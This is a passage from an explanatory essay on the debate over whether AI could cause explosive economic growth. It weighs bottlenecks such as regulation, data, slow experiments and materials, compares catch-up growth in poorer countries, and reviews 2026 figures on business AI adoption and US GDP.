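Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find much faster growth. In their model, research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the combined effect is strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and automates 5% of the work in other sectors.

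Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This doesn't refute the argument about bottlenecks, because much faster automation was already one of Clancy's two routes to explosive growth. The larger difference from Jones and Tonetti is how AI research feeds back on itself. Davidson and colleagues treat software research as a separate activity that AI can automate completely, while Jones and Tonetti model a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task.

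Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this single stock of ideas explains part of the disagreement. It means researchers in the model cannot concentrate on the tasks that are holding up growth, and AI cannot improve itself any faster than it improves everything else. Coey would also add digital workers, whose numbers could grow through investment, and let better machines make people more productive at the tasks they keep. He doubts that relationships estimated from more than forty years of data will still hold after the AI progress of the past three to five years. He admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model with them.

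Clancy has already answered the argument about concentrating research on bottlenecks, since firms had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century. The argument about digital workers is harder for him to dismiss, because no earlier machine could move from one job to another as a displaced worker does. If AI could move between jobs in this way, the historical rate of automation would be a poor guide to the future.

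Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to robots. Bayesian Investor argues that once people are no longer the bottleneck, it hardly matters how badly human tasks used to hold back the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some jobs for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or looking after a confused patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth depends on.

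## Could regulation, slow adoption and slow experiments keep growth ordinary?

Even when an AI can do a job, a business may still need scarce materials, a licence or months of testing before it can use that ability. Clancy thinks "a billion little bottlenecks" like these would keep slowing the automation of work. He lists many and suspects he has missed many more, because people tend to notice them only in the industries they work in. He and Besiroglu argue mainly about regulation, experiments and raw materials, and Besiroglu leaves several of the other examples unanswered.

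### Materials and data

Some industries might run short of a raw material, such as rare earth metals, and more intelligence would not help them. Besiroglu would take such a shortage seriously only if the economy depended on the material, even advanced technology could not replace it, and a great effort could not increase its supply, say, tenfold. He does not know whether rare earths meet these conditions, and Clancy does not argue that they do. A tenfold increase in supply could meet demand growing by 20% a year for almost thirteen years, which is long enough for growth to count as explosive.

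Data may be a harder problem. Much of what workers know is not written down, so a robot might have to learn a job by doing it, at the pace of a human apprentice. Clancy later told 80,000 Hours that programs can master chess by playing against themselves, but nobody has a good enough model of the physical world for robots to practise in the same way. Workers who see jobs disappearing might also refuse to share what they know.

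Besiroglu does not answer this in the debate, but an obvious answer is that an apprenticeship has to happen only once. After one robot has learned a job, its developer can copy the result to all the others. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which firms gather data by doing tasks and use the data to automate them. If the stock of machines is fixed, automation may be fast at first but is always slow in the end. For example, people's share of the tasks might fall to 10% after ten years, 5% after twenty and 2.5% after forty. But when the economy can also build more machines, growth eventually explodes, even if extra data become much less useful. This suggests that a shortage of data would delay explosive growth rather than prevent it, though the delay could be long.

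### Experiments that take time

Clancy points out that research alternates between thinking and testing, so faster thinking shortens only part of it. Testing can be slow because crops need a season to grow and a drug trial has to wait for the disease to progress. If tests take up 40% of a project and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes only two and a half times as fast. To make it go ten times as fast, researchers would also have to cut the testing time by three quarters.

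Besiroglu thinks more research effort could reduce the delays caused by slow experiments. Purely as an illustration, he imagines a thousand times more mental effort going into research. Today, engineers might launch a rocket, watch it blow up and launch an improved design the following year. With enough resources, they could launch tens or hundreds of designs at once. This would be wasteful, but worth the expense if slow experiments were holding back the economy. AI could also design more informative experiments and replace some physical tests with simulations of cars, rockets or chips.

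*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) examines how far research can speed up in this way. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, the research group Besiroglu co-founded. Standard growth models, including the one behind Besiroglu's feedback loop, assume that doubling research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

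Better tools can raise this limit. An accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, would let engineers test many changes at once. If such tools improve as quickly as research effort grows, the usual prediction of explosive growth still holds. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but it takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

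Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he says researchers have barely studied how quickly the limit rises. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem and a fixed time, to see when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Until someone runs this test, Besiroglu's confidence in parallel experiments is hard to check. Slow experiments matter less to Besiroglu's calculation of growth from digital workers alone, because that growth needs no new ideas.

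### Licences, approvals and bans

Regulation may be the most familiar obstacle on Clancy's list. American carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission, and drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Doctors, lawyers, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. Clancy expects governments to adapt these rules to AI eventually, but he expects democratic politics to make the process slow and messy.

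Besiroglu agrees that regulation could keep growth near its historical rate, and that it has arguably slowed nuclear energy and human genetic engineering. But he expects AI to be worth so much more than those technologies that people would have enormous incentives to remove or evade the rules. He also says the cost of training an AI system falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $10,500 ten years later. Hobbyists could afford that, so he thinks governments would need surveillance on a possibly unprecedented scale to restrict AI.

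Cheap training would make AI hard to ban, but it would do much less to weaken the rules Clancy lists. A hospital cannot secretly replace its doctors with AI, however little the AI cost to train. Explosive growth would also require vast numbers of digital workers, and governments could easily find the data centres that ran them.

Besiroglu makes a better argument in his paper with Erdil. They think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but would generally require lasting coordination across the world to do so. Suppose countries with 5% of world output allowed AI to do everything and grew by 30% a year, while the rest grew by 3%. World growth would be a little over 4% at first, but would pass 20% after about fifteen years. Long before then, other governments would probably notice the difference and come under pressure to relax their own rules.

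Clancy doubts that strong incentives reliably remove obstacles. He told 80,000 Hours that his job is to fund solutions to important problems in science, and that it is hard to persuade people to fix these problems even when the benefits are large.

Besiroglu also considers the darker possibility that the people who gained most from AI might end up writing the rules. If AI made human labour almost worthless, the owners of AI might no longer depend on workers. They could use AI to suppress protests and put their data centres far from cities, out of reach of sabotage.

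Clancy replies that this argument assumes AI will be as powerful as Besiroglu expects, which is the point in dispute. If a lack of data or some other obstacle makes AI less powerful, it will not have these political effects. Since the debate assumes AI that can do most jobs, Clancy cannot rely on the AI being incapable. But rules can stop even a capable AI from earning much, and Besiroglu expects those earnings to overcome the rules. A country that lifted its restrictions early could break this circle by showing other countries what the AI was worth.

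### Human performers and competition nobody wins

Customers may want a person to provide some services, however good the machine is. People still buy concert tickets when they could listen to excellent recordings, and many students prefer a teacher in the room. Voters could insist on human politicians and judges.

Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that this objection underestimates AI that can flexibly replace human workers. But better AI would not satisfy customers who specifically want a human performer. How much this preference would limit growth depends on what share of their income people would spend on services they want from humans, and Clancy does not estimate that share.

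Clancy also expects some AI to go into competition that adds nothing to total output. Political parties, rival advertisers and companies fighting over patents could use it against each other. If both sides in a lawsuit hired a thousand digital lawyers, the case might not end any sooner. Besiroglu does not respond to this point. But these contests would keep growth ordinary only if they absorbed most of the new digital workers or delayed work elsewhere, and Clancy does not show that they would.

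### Do the obstacles add up?

Clancy does not think any one of these obstacles would prevent explosive growth by itself. He expects different obstacles to matter in different industries, and some industries to face hardly any. Progress in those industries might be explosive, but their products would become cheap and make up only a small share of GDP unless people wanted vastly more of them.

Suppose an economy spends $50 of every $100 on goods that AI then makes 90% cheaper, and people respond by buying twice as many. They now spend $10 on those goods and still spend $50 on everything else, so the automated goods fall from half of all spending to a sixth. Statisticians weight each industry's growth by what people spend on its products, so further progress in making these goods adds a third as much to GDP growth as it once would have. Besiroglu himself points out that farming's share of the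 economy shrank in much the same way when machines took over ploughing and harvesting.

Clancy also finds many of Besiroglu's answers speculative. Nobody knows whether AI can learn enough from parallel experiments, design much better ones or replace them with simulations. It is also unknown whether AI's benefits would persuade governments to change their rules, or whether AI would weaken workers' political influence. Clancy accepts that some combination of answers to these questions would lead to explosive growth, but he suspects that most would not.

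How much this matters depends on how many of Besiroglu's five answers have to be right. Suppose each has an independent 70% chance of being right. If explosive growth required all five, its chance would be 17%, which is within Clancy's range. But some of the answers are alternatives to each other. Parallel experiments, better design and simulation could each save time, and either reform or the loss of workers' influence could change the rules. If explosive growth required only one answer from each of these two groups, its chance would be 89%. Both calculations are too simple, since some industries would need several solutions at once, but they show how two people could agree about each obstacle and still disagree about growth.

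### Why don't poorer countries grow by 20% a year?

Clancy gave his best evidence that small obstacles add up in the 80,000 Hours interview, a year after the 2023 article. He imagined 100 billion digital scientists producing blueprints for technology that people would otherwise take fifty years to invent, and asked whether an economy could then advance by fifty years in one. Many countries already have a similar opportunity, because the technology they use widely is about fifty years behind America's. They can buy equipment from existing factories, borrow from abroad and skip stages, such as by adopting mobile phones without first building landlines. Yet the most successful of them grew by about 10% a year, with perhaps an occasional year at 15%. Growth of 20% a year is very rare, and Clancy says it has only happened when a small country discovered natural resources.

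In the debate, Besiroglu uses the same kind of catch-up growth (fast growth in a poorer country that adopts existing technology) to support his own side. He says that China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea achieved double-digit growth, so nobody should start by assuming that a large acceleration is extremely unlikely. Clancy grants that these cases are a reason to give explosive growth some chance.

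Arithmetic partly explains the 10% limit. Fifty years of growth at 2% multiply income by about 2.7. A country that closed a gap of that size in ten years, while the leading economy kept growing at 2%, would average less than 13% a year, so it would not reach 20% even without obstacles. But China and South Korea started with much larger income gaps and still did not sustain 20%.

A more important difference is that a country catching up gets new technology without new workers. It still has to educate its people and move them from farms into factories and offices. Besiroglu expects explosive growth mainly because an economy could build digital workers, which no catching-up country could do. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how quickly a society can use new inventions than of how quickly it could grow with an almost unlimited workforce.

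The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* also gives reasons to doubt that more inventions would be enough. It describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who studied more than four decades of data on American firms. They found that firms get at least as many ideas for each dollar of research as they used to, and that those ideas still help firms grow. Firms in general are growing more slowly for some other reason. The group suggests that ideas may be spreading more slowly between firms, that the workforce is growing more slowly, or that regulation is to blame. This only partly supports Clancy's case, because digital workers would make up for a slowly growing workforce, and Besiroglu's feedback loop would be stronger if ideas were not getting harder to find.

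### What has happened by 2026?

When 80,000 Hours asked Clancy what would make him think explosive growth was more likely, his main answer was fast adoption of AI across a wide range of industries, rather than only in the few with low barriers to it. A weaker sign, in his view, would be smaller research teams, which would suggest that scientists were using AI for work that co-authors would otherwise do. The progress of language models had already made him somewhat less confident in his scepticism. He had once worked full-time on summarising academic research, and he could see AI taking over that job.

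The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it would reach 90% in about eight years, though adoption could speed up. In health care and social assistance, the share rose from 18.1% to 27.6%, so licensing rules have not kept AI out of that sector.

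AI use still varies widely by sector and firm size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI in May 2026, compared with about 14% in retail, and that use had been fairly steady in many sectors since December. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reported that by October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, but only 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50 did. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so these numbers cannot be compared with figures from before then.

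Another measure suggests much wider adoption. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Some firms may pay for AI they seldom use, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The two measures may also cover different kinds of business.

These figures also count a clinic that uses AI to write letters the same way as one that uses it to diagnose patients. Among businesses using AI in the winter of 2025–26, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect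 on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. Growth of 20% a year would require the growth rate to rise by about 18 percentage points. Adoption is spreading across industries, as Clancy's test requires, but most firms do not yet seem to use AI for much of their work.

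American growth has been strong recently, though not unusual. GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026), compared with an average of 3.1% since 1947 (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). Investment in AI has been very large, but much of the money went on imported equipment, so it added less to American GDP than the spending suggests. Productivity rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

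Output per worker is rising quickly in a few American industries that use a lot of AI, while their payrolls shrink, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). These figures fit Clancy's expectation that fast progress in a few industries need not speed up the whole economy, but it is too early to use them to test Besiroglu's forecast.
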